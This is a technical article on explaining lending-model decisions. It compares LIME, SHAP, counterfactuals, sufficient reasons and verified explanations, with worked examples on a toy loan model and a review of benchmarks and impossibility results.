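| 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
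| 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Very large | Almost 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The model approves this applicant whether their credit history is long or short, so a faithful local score for history should be close to zero. The narrow kernel gives a score near that. The very wide kernel gives a long history as high a score as low debt, because it describes the average effect over all eight profiles.

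But the narrow kernel does worse elsewhere. If we count outputs above 0.5 as approvals, the formula for a width of 1.20 gets all eight decisions right, while the formula for 0.66 wrongly refuses people with a stable income, high debt and a long history. This is why Sokol and Flach want separate measurements near the case and on the whole dataset.

These figures do not depend on chance, because the model is small enough for LIME to use every profile. At a width of 1.20, a sample could instead contain every profile once except the applicant with a stable income, high debt and a long history. The score for a long history would then fall from 0.22 to 0.08, and the score for low debt would rise from 0.44 to 0.58.

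With thirty yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion possible profiles, so LIME has to sample. If it draws 5,000 variations and changes each feature half the time, a typical variation differs from the applicant in 15 features and has almost no weight. With a kernel width of 1.20, the 5,000 variations are equivalent to only about 210 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula for weighted samples. With a width of 0.66, a handful of the closest variations carry most of the weight, which is too few to estimate thirty scores reliably. A wider kernel makes the scores more stable but less accurate as a description of the applicant.

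The choice of features also adds errors. Suppose LIME groups incomes from £30,000 to £50,000 into one range, and the lender's model requires at least £45,000. LIME's formula cannot distinguish applicants who earn £32,000 and £48,000, although the model treats them differently. To run the model on a variation, the software also has to turn the range back into a number. Sokol and Flach explain that it draws one at random from the range, so in this example about a quarter of the draws pass the income test. They add that grouping numbers into ranges before sampling makes the variations closer to the whole population than to people similar to the applicant, and only the weights counteract this.

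Fixing the random seed makes every run return the same scores but does not make them more reliable, because another seed would have produced different scores. A requirement for stable scores should therefore call for tests with different seeds: *in 100 runs with different seeds, LIME shall give the same two features the highest scores at least 99 times.* The numbers are again only illustrative.

### What the variants have repaired

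Knab and colleagues list 48 variants of LIME and sort them by the problems they address: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. By a count of their table, 23 variants address fidelity and 20 address stability, including 11 that address both. Only three address efficiency.

Many of the modified versions of LIME address the weaknesses above. DLIME groups the training data into clusters and uses the applicant's nearest neighbours instead of random variations. S-LIME estimates how many samples are needed for a stable explanation, which Sokol and Flach's sheet lists as an open question. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fidelity, and US-LIME concentrates on samples near the decision boundary. BayLIME can combine the samples with prior knowledge, so that the scores depend less on which samples are drawn.

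Other variants replace the linear formula. QLIME fits a quadratic formula, but even one with every product of two features cannot reproduce the loan model exactly, because its rule also depends on all three features at once. LIMEtree fits a regression tree, and a tree with three questions would match the loan model exactly. For a model with hundreds of features, though, the tree may become too large to read.

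It is hard to tell how well these repairs work. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the variants. Many papers compare their variant only with standard LIME, and those that include other variants mostly use S-LIME or BayLIME, whose code is available. Many also report only some of the relevant measures, so a variant that improves stability may do worse on measures the paper doesn't report. The review therefore shows which problems researchers have worked on but doesn't rank the solutions.

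The variants' names are also easy to confuse. S-LIME and s-LIME are different methods, as are G-LIME, gLIME and GLIME, and the review itself cites the reference for GLIME when describing gLIME. A contract that requires one of these variants should therefore specify the publication and code version.

### SHAP and counterfactual software

Computing exact SHAP scores requires the model's average output for every subset of the features, and thirty features have more than a billion subsets. *ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) describes two ways the SHAP software avoids this. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees and tree ensembles to compute exact scores quickly. KernelSHAP works with any model, but it can be slow, and its estimates vary. A supplier whose model is a tree ensemble can therefore use TreeSHAP to meet a requirement for identical explanations without fixing a seed. A supplier that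 uses KernelSHAP for a neural network has to fix the seed or show that the variation is small.

Exact scores still depend on the reference population. For the same approved applicant with a stable income, low debt and a short history, three different references give these exact results:

| Reference | Stable income | Low debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight profiles, equally common | +0.42 | +0.29 | −0.08 |
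| One refused applicant with an unstable income, high debt and a short history | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| One approved applicant with a stable income, high debt and a long history | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

Depending on the reference population, an applicant's short credit history can contribute nothing to an explanation, a little, or as much as the applicant's low debt. Shapley values have proven properties that other scores lack, but these properties do not determine which reference population to use. A lender could keep an awkward factor out of its explanations by choosing a convenient reference population. The contract should therefore name the population, as the commentary on Regulation B does for scorecards.

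Counterfactual software has to meet different requirements. DiCE, whose name stands for "diverse counterfactual explanations", searches for several small changes to an input that lead to another prediction. Buyers can judge it by three properties:

- *Validity* means that the change really leads to the other prediction, which a tester can check by running the model again.
- *Feasibility* means that the person could make the change. The software cannot work this out from the model, so the lender has to enter constraints, for example that credit history cannot grow by years within a month.
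- *Diversity* means that the suggestions differ from one another. For the refused applicant with a stable income, high debt and a short history, a diverse pair would contain both low debt and a long history.

Feasibility is the most difficult of these. Afful notes that correlated features and domain-specific constraints make it hard to define. For example, a new job might raise an applicant's income but reset their time with the employer, which the model may also use. A counterfactual that changes only the income would be valid, yet the applicant might follow the advice and be refused again. DiCE users can also choose how to measure distance, and their choice can affect which change counts as the smallest.

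The bank's contract required every smallest set of changes, but a search designed to return varied suggestions can miss some of them. Trying every combination is more reliable if the model is small or the limit on the number of changes is low.

Afful built ExplainBench to compare LIME, SHAP and DiCE on court, income and loan data. Afful announces a quantitative comparison but reports no scores, so the bank cannot use the paper to determine which tool would do best on its loans.

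### 112 questions for 23 tools

LIME, SHAP and DiCE explain predictions, but people also ask about the data and how the model was built. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) lists 112 such questions and records which of them 23 software tools can answer. Fourteen of the tools specialise in explanation, and the other nine are *AutoML* products, which choose and tune a model automatically. The table gives the number of questions for each part of the workflow and the main findings on coverage.

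| Part of the work | Questions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 21 | Better in commercial tools than in open-source ones |
| Set-up of the analysis | 11 | No explanation tool answers any; the best AutoML tools answer 7 |
| Predictions | 17 | The main focus of open-source explanation tools |
| Quality of the model | 17 | Often weak in open-source explanation tools |
| Learning process | 19 | Limited, even in AutoML tools |
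| Diagnosis and advice | 27 | No tool answers any |

Most tools can show which features most influence a model overall. Only Captum can identify the training examples that most influenced a particular prediction, although Sokol and Flach include this in their provenance item. No tool reports whether those examples resemble the case at hand, or how the model performs on typical and untypical examples. None of the tools explains what output to expect from the model, how it is tested, whether the chosen metric fits the business goals or what would count as success.

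The zero for diagnosis is less serious than it looks, because many of the 27 diagnosis questions ask for advice on improving a model. They include whether the model overfits, whether the training process has dealt with missing data and how to reduce unfairness. Paterakis and colleagues wrote them for a language-model assistant that they propose but have not built. No catalogue requires an explanation tool to suggest better settings for the training program. Without these 27 questions, the bank would have 85.

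Paterakis and colleagues are also not neutral. Three of the five work for JADBio, an AutoML vendor whose product is among the 23 and ties with Amazon's SageMaker Autopilot for the best result on set-up questions. The other two work for Honda's European research institute, which partly funded the project. The five declare no competing interests. The questions about model quality are partly based on reports that commercial AutoML products already produce, which favours them.

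The survey describes the tools as of around the end of 2024, so some may have gained functions since. Its questions come from the literature and existing software, and Paterakis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their approach with users. They assign each question to data scientists, data analysts or domain experts, but none to refused applicants, although the question about small changes that would change the prediction would suit them well.

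The survey also records only whether a tool answers a question, not whether the answer is right. One of the 112 questions is which features influenced a given prediction and by how much. A tool that prints SHAP scores counts as answering it, whether it gives the short credit history a score of −0.50, −0.08 or 0.

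## What can be proved about an explanation?

All three scores for the short credit history are exact Shapley values, each for a different reference population. Proving that a score is exact therefore doesn't establish whether the history mattered to the decision. Sufficient reasons can be used to prove whether it did.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Let *f* be the model and *v* the applicant's values. A set *S* of features is *sufficient* if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*) for every permitted input *x* that agrees with *v* on all features in *S*. A sufficient set is a *sufficient reason* if removing any feature from it makes it no longer sufficient. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call this an abductive explanation and point out that it can be read as a rule: if the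 features in *S* have these values, the model makes this prediction.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation minimal if every value in it is needed, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer values. The loan model has two sufficient reasons to refuse an applicant with an unstable income, high debt and a short history. One is the unstable income, and the other is the high debt together with the short history. Both are minimal, but only the first is minimum, because it has one value and the second has two.

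The standard way to find a sufficient reason is a deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's value and tries to free one feature at a time. At each step it asks a *solver*, a program that either finds a permitted input with a different prediction or proves that none exists. For the approved applicant with a stable income, low debt and a short history, it runs as follows:

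1. Free income, with low debt and a short history fixed. The solver finds a refusal, for an unstable income, so income goes back to being fixed.
2. Free debt, with a stable income and a short history fixed. The solver finds a refusal, for high debt, so debt also goes back to being fixed.
3. Free history, with a stable income and low debt fixed. The model approves both a short and a long history, so the solver proves that no refusal exists and history stays free.

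The result is {stable income, low debt}. One pass is enough because freeing more features only adds inputs that might change the prediction. If the algorithm couldn't free income at the start, it can't do so later. A model with thirty features takes only thirty questions, but each question can be hard to answer.

Features that the algorithm has freed must stay free while it tests the next one. For an applicant with all three advantages, freeing debt alone or history alone never changes the approval, but freeing both can. The result also depends on the order of the tests. For the refused applicant with all three disadvantages, an algorithm that starts with income returns high debt and a short history, while one that tests income last returns the unstable income. A supplier could therefore keep an awkward reason out of a letter by choosing the order. A contract can prevent this by requiring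 all sufficient reasons, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Sufficient reasons also determine the smallest changes that would reverse a decision, which the bank's contract requires in every refusal letter. Huang and Marques-Silva call the features in such a change a contrastive explanation. Each smallest change includes at least one feature from every sufficient reason and no unnecessary features. The refused applicant with two sufficient reasons must therefore change income and either debt or history, and the letter should list both options.

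### Shapley values for the same applicant

Lloyd Shapley devised his values in game theory, to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. For a prediction, the features are the players. The calculation needs a *value function* φ(*S*), which gives the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known. If the three features are independent and each value is equally likely, φ(*S*) is the average over all profiles that agree with the applicant on *S*. With *m* features, the score of feature *i* is

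score(*i*) = Σ |*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! × [φ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − φ(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. This is the same as revealing the features in every possible order and averaging the change that each feature causes. Three features have six orders. For the approved applicant, each starts at the average prediction of 0.375 and ends at 1:

| Order | Stable income | Low debt | Short history |
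|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, history | +0.375 | +0.250 | 0 |
| Income, history, debt | +0.375 | +0.500 | −0.250 |
| Debt, income, history | +0.500 | +0.125 | 0 |
| Debt, history, income | +0.500 | +0.125 | 0 |
| History, income, debt | +0.250 | +0.500 | −0.125 |
| History, debt, income | +0.500 | +0.250 | −0.125 |
| **Average** | **+0.417** | **+0.292** | **−0.083** |

The averages add up to 0.625, the difference between 1 and 0.375.

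For a given value function, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.
- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same difference to every set receive the same score.
- *Null player*: a feature that makes no difference to any set receives zero.
- *Additivity*: if a value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

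The axioms do not require a score of zero for the short history, because adding it to the set {stable income} lowers the average output from 0.75 to 0.5. But the short history appears in no sufficient reason for this approval.

### Does the score for history mislead?

Huang and Marques-Silva consider such scores misleading. They call a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and they expect relevant features to have nonzero scores and irrelevant features to score zero. Shapley values can violate both expectations. One of their examples is a model that copies its second feature if the first is 1, and its third feature if the first is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the model returns 0 whatever the third feature is, yet that feature scores 1/8. For the input (1, 1, 1), the first feature belongs to a sufficient reason but scores zero, because its positive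 and negative contributions cancel out.

They then used a computer to search models with three and four yes-or-no features. They found predictions where an irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, and others where a relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one doesn't. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), the same problems occur in regression models. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still give Shapley values as a prime example of explanations that provably lack rigour.

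The usual defence is that the two methods provide different information. A sufficient reason identifies the feature values that guarantee this decision. A Shapley value measures how much learning a feature's value shifts the expected output, averaged over what one might already know about the other features. For example, someone who knows only that the applicant has a stable income should become more pessimistic on learning of the applicant's short history.

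A feature's Shapley value depends on the value function used to compute it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two, which coincide only if the features are independent. The *interventional* one sets the unknown features to reference values regardless of the known ones, while the *conditional* one takes into account what the known features reveal about the rest. Suppose a model approves exactly the half of applicants who have a stable income, and an applicant's postcode always reveals which half they belong to. For an approved applicant, the interventional scores are 0.5 for income and 0 for postcode. The conditional scores are 0.25 each, although the model never uses the postcode. But the interventional version tests the model on applicants who could not exist, and researchers disagree about which version to prefer. The paper recommends that anyone who presents Shapley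 scores state which version they computed.

Some of the critics' replies are stronger than others. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a follow-up report, notes that the results do not depend on the choice between minimal and minimum explanations. It also reports that the scores do not correlate with the information in adversarial examples, which show what small changes alter a prediction. This matters more to a refused applicant, who wants to know about such changes, than to a developer who wants to know how a feature shifts the model's output on average.

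In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé argue against abandoning Shapley values in explanations and offer a new definition that avoids the flaws. One way to get such scores is to change the value function so that a set of features has value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The approved applicant's income and debt then score 0.5 each, and the history scores 0. However, Huang and Marques-Silva show that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for some models whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute. A fast method for computing scores that always respect relevance is therefore unlikely to exist for these models.

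The defence is right that a score of −0.083 correctly answers a precise question, but a letter giving the reasons for a decision answers a different one. A lender can avoid the dispute by requiring sufficient reasons or counterfactuals in these letters and using Shapley values to study the model.

### How far exact methods scale

According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general. A proof about the exact values does not cover estimates of them. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's estimates with exact values for 3,200 predictions on six datasets, and the feature rankings matched for only 113 predictions.

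Sufficient reasons are easy to find for a decision tree. To test whether a set of fixed feature values guarantees the prediction, a program looks for a path that is consistent with those values but ends in a different answer. For a tree with 1,024 paths and thirty features, finding a sufficient reason takes at most about 30,000 path checks, which a computer completes almost instantly. The task is hard for random forests and neural networks because no such list of paths is available for the model as a whole.

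For neural networks, researchers usually limit how far the free features, those outside the explanation, can change. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for image classifiers with a system called VeriX+. An explanation is a set of pixels that, if they stay fixed, guarantee the prediction as long as the brightness of each other pixel changes by no more than a set limit. The limit is 5% for handwritten digits and 1% for photographs of traffic signs and everyday objects.

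VeriX+ speeds up the deletion algorithm in three ways. First, it uses *bound propagation*, which follows a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to calculate limits on the output. These limits show how far each pixel could lower the predicted class's score, and VeriX+ starts by trying to free the pixels that could lower it least. Second, it tests large groups of pixels and splits a group only if the test fails. Third, it checks the most likely rival class first, because if the prediction changes, it will probably change to that class.

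The following averages are for test images on which at least one pixel has to stay fixed:

| Network | Pixels in image | Older VeriX | VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 784 | 187 pixels, 92 s | 180 pixels, 28 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 784 | 106 pixels, 439 s | 101 pixels, 42 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 1,024 | 529 pixels, 615 s | 334 pixels, 150 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1,024 | 569 pixels, 1,898 s | 356 pixels, 251 s |
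| Objects, fully connected | 1,024 | 589 pixels, 438 s | 466 pixels, 239 s |
| Objects, convolutional | 1,024 | 665 pixels, 1,617 s | 554 pixels, 371 s |

These networks are tiny. The fully connected one for digits has two hidden layers of ten neurons and about 8,000 weights. Its explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones, so a large explanation is a useful sign that the prediction may be wrong.

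Later methods handle larger networks by giving up some precision. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a much smaller version of the network, built so that any explanation sufficient for the smaller version is also sufficient for the original. It then refines the smaller version as needed. A user can stop the refinement early and accept an explanation that is sufficient but longer than necessary.

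FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, replaces the network's output with linear upper and lower bounds. A prediction guaranteed by the bounds also holds for the network, but loose bounds can make an irrelevant pixel look necessary. FAME adds up the worst-case effects of many pixels and lets them vary together, so it doesn't have to choose in advance the order in which to test them. On the convolutional network for traffic signs, it took 7.4 seconds and kept 322 pixels in the explanation, against 185 seconds and 338 pixels for VeriX+. On the fully connected network, it was also faster but kept more pixels, 333 against 313.

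The size of the improvement is uncertain. For the fully connected digit network, Boumazouza and colleagues report 280 pixels for VeriX+, while Wu and colleagues reported 180 for the same design and the same 5% limit.

The largest network in the FAME experiments, ResNet-2B, has five convolutional layers and classifies photographs of objects. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's main procedure took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The paper gives a lower average, 241, for the full method, which includes final checks. With both, more than half of the pixels remained in the explanation on average, and nobody knows how many of those are necessary.

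A lending model with thirty features has far fewer inputs than these images. But a bank would want a guarantee over the full range of incomes, and the bounds loosen as the range grows. The bank should therefore try the solver on its own model before promising proofs in a contract.

### Guarantees from sampling

If an exact proof cannot be obtained, a random sample can still support a guarantee with a known margin of error. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) certify a property they call stability. They keep the highest-scoring quarter of the features, blank out the rest and test whether the prediction stays the same when some of the blanked-out features are restored. In the catalogues, stability instead means that similar inputs receive similar explanations.

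In their opening example, a model correctly classifies a loggerhead sea turtle from only the parts of a photograph that LIME selected. Restoring three more parts changes the prediction to "coral reef".

An explanation has *hard stability* at radius *r* if no addition of up to *r* features changes the prediction. *Soft stability* measures the share of these additions that leave the prediction unchanged. The procedure for certifying it has three steps:

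1. Draw *N* additions at random, with every set of up to *r* features equally likely.
2. Run the model on each and record whether the prediction stays the same.
3. Report the share that stayed the same.

If the number of samples *N* is at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), the reported share is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ. Jin and colleagues set both ε and δ to 0.1, which requires 150 samples, however many features the model has. If 141 of the 150 additions leave the prediction unchanged, the true share is at least 84%, with 90% confidence. A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence would require about 18,400 samples.

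The same sample can support only a weakened claim about hard stability. If no sampled addition changes the prediction, we can certify with 90% confidence that at most one in ten additions would change it. Unlike a sufficient reason, this certificate does not rule out exceptions.

Drawing every set with equal probability also favours large additions. If an explanation leaves out 22 features, there are 1,794 ways to add at most three of them, and only 22 of these add a single feature. The overall rate can therefore be good even when the rate for single features is poor. Jin and colleagues mention a more cautious alternative that measures the rate separately for each size and uses the lowest.

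Tests of the procedure used 2,000 photographs and 10,653 short texts. For image classifiers, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from two gradient-based methods, and all four were more stable than a random choice of features. For a text classifier, differences in stability between the methods were less clear.

An earlier method offers a true guarantee of hard stability, but only for a *smoothed* model, which averages its predictions over many randomly blanked-out versions of the input. If the smoothed model keeps each feature with 25% probability, the guarantee covers at most two added features, and the smoothing makes predictions less accurate. The sampling certificate applies to the original model and covers more added features. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on how features are blanked out and how many the explanation keeps, and that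 a statistical guarantee may not be enough when the stakes are high.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Some proofs show that a guarantee is impossible. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can learn from attribution scores how the model would respond to a change in one feature. For example, an applicant might want to use the score for income to find out whether earning more would raise the chance of approval.

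Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method satisfies the efficiency axiom. If a model is a sum of functions that each use a single feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the reference population includes some values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do.

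A rule such as "a positive score means that more income helps" uses scores to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart. Under these assumptions, the worst-case success rates of any such rule on the two kinds of model add up to at most 100%, which tossing a coin also achieves.

For example, if income is a model's only feature, completeness requires income's score to equal the model's output minus its average output. If two such models both give an applicant who earns £40,000 a 60% chance of approval, and both average 40% over the population, income scores +0.2 in both. Yet the chance of approval may rise with income around £40,000 in one model and fall in the other, as long as differences at other incomes keep the averages equal. The proof constructs such pairs for any score and any local behaviour.

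This is a worst-case result, so it may not hold for the models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether the scores can be used to tell if a feature should go up or down, and if the model is sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

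The theorem does not rule out every way of finding the effect of a change. For a linear model, scores do show that effect. For very small changes, the gradient (the slope of the model's output at the applicant's values) gives the right answer. For larger changes, a user can run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a model responds noticeably to small changes in ten features. They assume a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. A bank needs far fewer runs to find the effect of one applicant's income.

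*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on rankings of correlated features. Suppose income and savings are so closely correlated that one model can rely more on income and another more on savings, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and savings first for the other. A ranking that stays the same for both must misrepresent one model or leave the two features unranked. This confirms the suspicion that Sokol and Flach's demand for comparable explanations across models conflicts with soundness.

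### Permitted inputs and human readers

A sufficient reason depends on which inputs the solver may consider. The usual definition allows every combination of values, including some that no applicant could have. If nobody with a stable income had both high debt and a short history, "stable income" alone would guarantee approval for every real applicant. A solver without this information would still include low debt, so its guarantee would be true but its explanation would be longer than necessary. It is worse for the bank to exclude a combination that does occur, because the proof then no longer covers every applicant.

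A limit on changes has a similar effect. With a limit of 5%, a guarantee for someone who earns £40,000 covers incomes from £38,000 to £42,000. The explanation might leave out income, even though the model would refuse the same person at £30,000. A contract that requires sufficient reasons should therefore state the permitted inputs, just as one that requires Shapley values should name the reference population. For the sampling certificate, the contract should state what the model receives in place of a missing feature.

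The definitions don't cover whether a reader understands the explanation, so no proof based on them can show that someone will. A set of 356 pixels can guarantee that a network recognises a traffic sign without helping a driver understand why. Wu and colleagues measured the size of their explanations but left their usefulness to people for future work. Even a short, provably correct reason can mislead. An applicant who reads "approved because of stable income and low debt" may conclude that low debt is essential, although the loan model would also have approved them with high debt and a long history.

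## Can an explanation be checked against a known right answer?

Mistakes in explanations of the loan model are easy to find because anyone can read its whole rule. Researchers apply the same idea more widely by building a model or dataset whose workings they know, running an explanation method on it and comparing the result with the right answer. When a bank has trained a network on real loans, nobody has the correct explanation scores to compare with.

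### Unit tests for attribution methods

Programmers often check a function with *unit tests*, small cases for which they know the correct output. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, did the same for feature attribution. They set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network shows one kind of behaviour:

- Weighted sum: the output adds up the features with fixed weights.
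- Conflict: a yes-or-no feature cancels the effect of another feature. A normal temperature suggests that a patient is at low risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug against fever.
- Interaction: a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of another, as when salary counts for more if the applicant is old.
- Meaningful zero: the output depends on a feature being zero, such as a heart rate.
- Irrelevant inputs: some features raise the scores of all classes equally, so they never change the prediction.
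- AND and OR: the output follows a logical rule.

They ran six methods from the Captum software library on 1,000 cases per network, usually with ten features. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values by changing the inputs. Input × Gradient multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients also use the network's internal computations. The table shows the average squared error, except for irrelevant inputs, where it shows the average squared score those inputs received.

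| Behaviour | DeepLIFT | Input × Gradient | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| Meaningful zero | 0 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant inputs | 62.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0.094 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.064 |
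| OR | 0 | 3.287 | 0 | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

Every method passes the weighted-sum test, but none passes the conflict test. When one feature cancels another, the gradients inside the network drop to zero, so the gradient-based methods give both features a score of zero.

DeepLIFT's error of 62.9 comes from the Captum software. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. DeepLIFT's inventors recommended a normalisation step for explanations of the raw scores, but Captum applied it only to explanations of the probabilities. When Lee and colleagues explained the raw scores and added the step, the error fell to zero.

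Some of the other errors depend on how Lee and colleagues define the right answer. They mostly use the change in the output when they set a feature to zero, and if two features interact, that change depends on which one they set to zero first. Suppose each unit of salary is worth 1 point for young applicants and 3 for old ones, so an old applicant with a salary of 10 gets 30 points. The benchmark sets salary to zero first, which removes all 30 points, so salary gets 30 and age gets nothing. An exact Shapley value averages both orders and gives salary 20 and age 10. The benchmark counts the Shapley split as an error, although it is a reasonable way to share the 30 points. In the conflict test, the benchmark instead sets the yes-or-no feature to zero first.

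The test for a meaningful zero has a more serious problem. Lee and colleagues want a method to give a heart rate of zero a nonzero score. But their appendix defines the right score as the change in the output when the heart rate is set to zero. If the heart rate is already zero, the output doesn't change, so the right score is zero, which the test was meant to count as an error.

KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same values, so their definitions do not explain why KernelSHAP does so much worse on conflict, AND and OR. Too few samples are a more likely cause than the linear surrogate that KernelSHAP fits, which Lee and colleagues blame. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this kind of weighted regression yields the exact Shapley value.

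### A benchmark with three features

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trained a network on artificial data with three features between 0 and 1. The label is positive if

0.5 sin(π*x*₁/2) + 0.25 sin(π*x*₂/2) + 0.125 sin(π*x*₃/2) > 0.6.

They take the right answer from the trained network, not from this formula. For each case, they lower one feature by 0.01 and record how far the network's output falls. They then score how closely each method's division of importance among the features matches these falls, where 1 is a perfect match. The plain gradient scored 0.98 and LORE, a rule-based method, 0.78. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scored 0.64, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

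The gradient's success is expected, since gradients are accurate for changes as small as 0.01. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP compared each case with an input of zeros, so they did not measure the effect of a small change. The result is useful to a bank that wants to know how a slightly higher income would change an applicant's score, but it is little help in deciding which method best explains why an applicant scored far above the average.

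### Defining the problem before the method

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that this confusion is typical of the field. Researchers usually invent an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. LIME's creators, for example, never defined which features it should highlight. Whatever LIME highlighted counted as important by definition, so its output could not be wrong.

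Haufe and colleagues want developers to reverse their order of work by finding out what information people need, turning that into a formal requirement and only then designing a method. Developers should next analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers, leaving improvements in robustness and other secondary qualities until last. Haufe and colleagues consider existing frameworks, including Sokol and Flach's fact sheets, too abstract to give concrete rules for a particular use. They admit that no formal check can show whether a definition captures what people wanted, and recommend that teams from several disciplines agree on the definition.

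One example of a formal requirement is the *statistical association property*, which a method has if it gives a nonzero score only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome. Many popular methods fail this requirement on a problem with just two features.

### A useful feature that predicts nothing

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's bank balance and how long ago their salary arrived. People who will repay tend to save, which raises their balance. But the balance also rises on payday and falls over the month, and the timing of payday has nothing to do with repayment. Let the signal be +1 for the half of applicants who will repay and −1 for the half who will default. Let the payday effect be −2, 0 or +2, each equally common in both groups. Feature 1, the balance, is the signal plus the payday effect:

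| | Payday effect −2 | Payday effect 0 | Payday effect +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will repay | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Will default | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Feature 2 is the payday effect alone. It can't predict repayment by itself, because half of the applicants repay whatever its value. The balance alone gives the right prediction for only two-thirds of applicants, because balances of −1 and 1 occur in both groups. Subtracting the payday effect from the balance leaves exactly the signal, so the best model gives the balance a weight of 1 and feature 2 a weight of −1, approves everyone with a positive result and makes no mistakes. Statisticians call feature 2 a *suppressor variable*, because it helps the model remove noise from another feature.

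Suppose an applicant who will repay, and whose salary arrived long ago, has a balance of −1 and a payday effect of −2. In a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so the balance scores −1 and the payday effect scores +2. A letter based on these scores would say that the lender approved the loan because of the date of payday and despite the balance. The conditional Shapley value is 0.5 for each feature.

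Haufe and colleagues give the medical example of a disease that may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model has to correct for age, and its explanations will list age as important. They cite proofs that LIME, both versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all give importance to suppressors such as age. An interpretable model does not solve the problem either, because anyone who reads the lender's formula sees two weights of equal size.

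A requirement such as "the explanation shall flag only features related to the outcome" therefore rules out most common attribution methods, even if the software computes them perfectly. A loan officer who assumes the explanation meets this requirement might reject a flawless model because it seems to base decisions on applicants' paydays. The same can happen with a protected attribute such as sex, because a high score may mean either that the model discriminates or that it is removing the attribute's influence from another feature.

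### Truth about the model and truth about the data

The explanation was right to name the payday effect, because the model uses it. If the payday entry changes from −2 to 0 while the balance stays at −1, the output falls from 1 to −1 and the lender refuses the loan. An explanation that omitted the payday effect would hide this dependence.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) support this reply for lending in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict defaults and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten of the features with their averages, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, which gives credit only to features the model uses.

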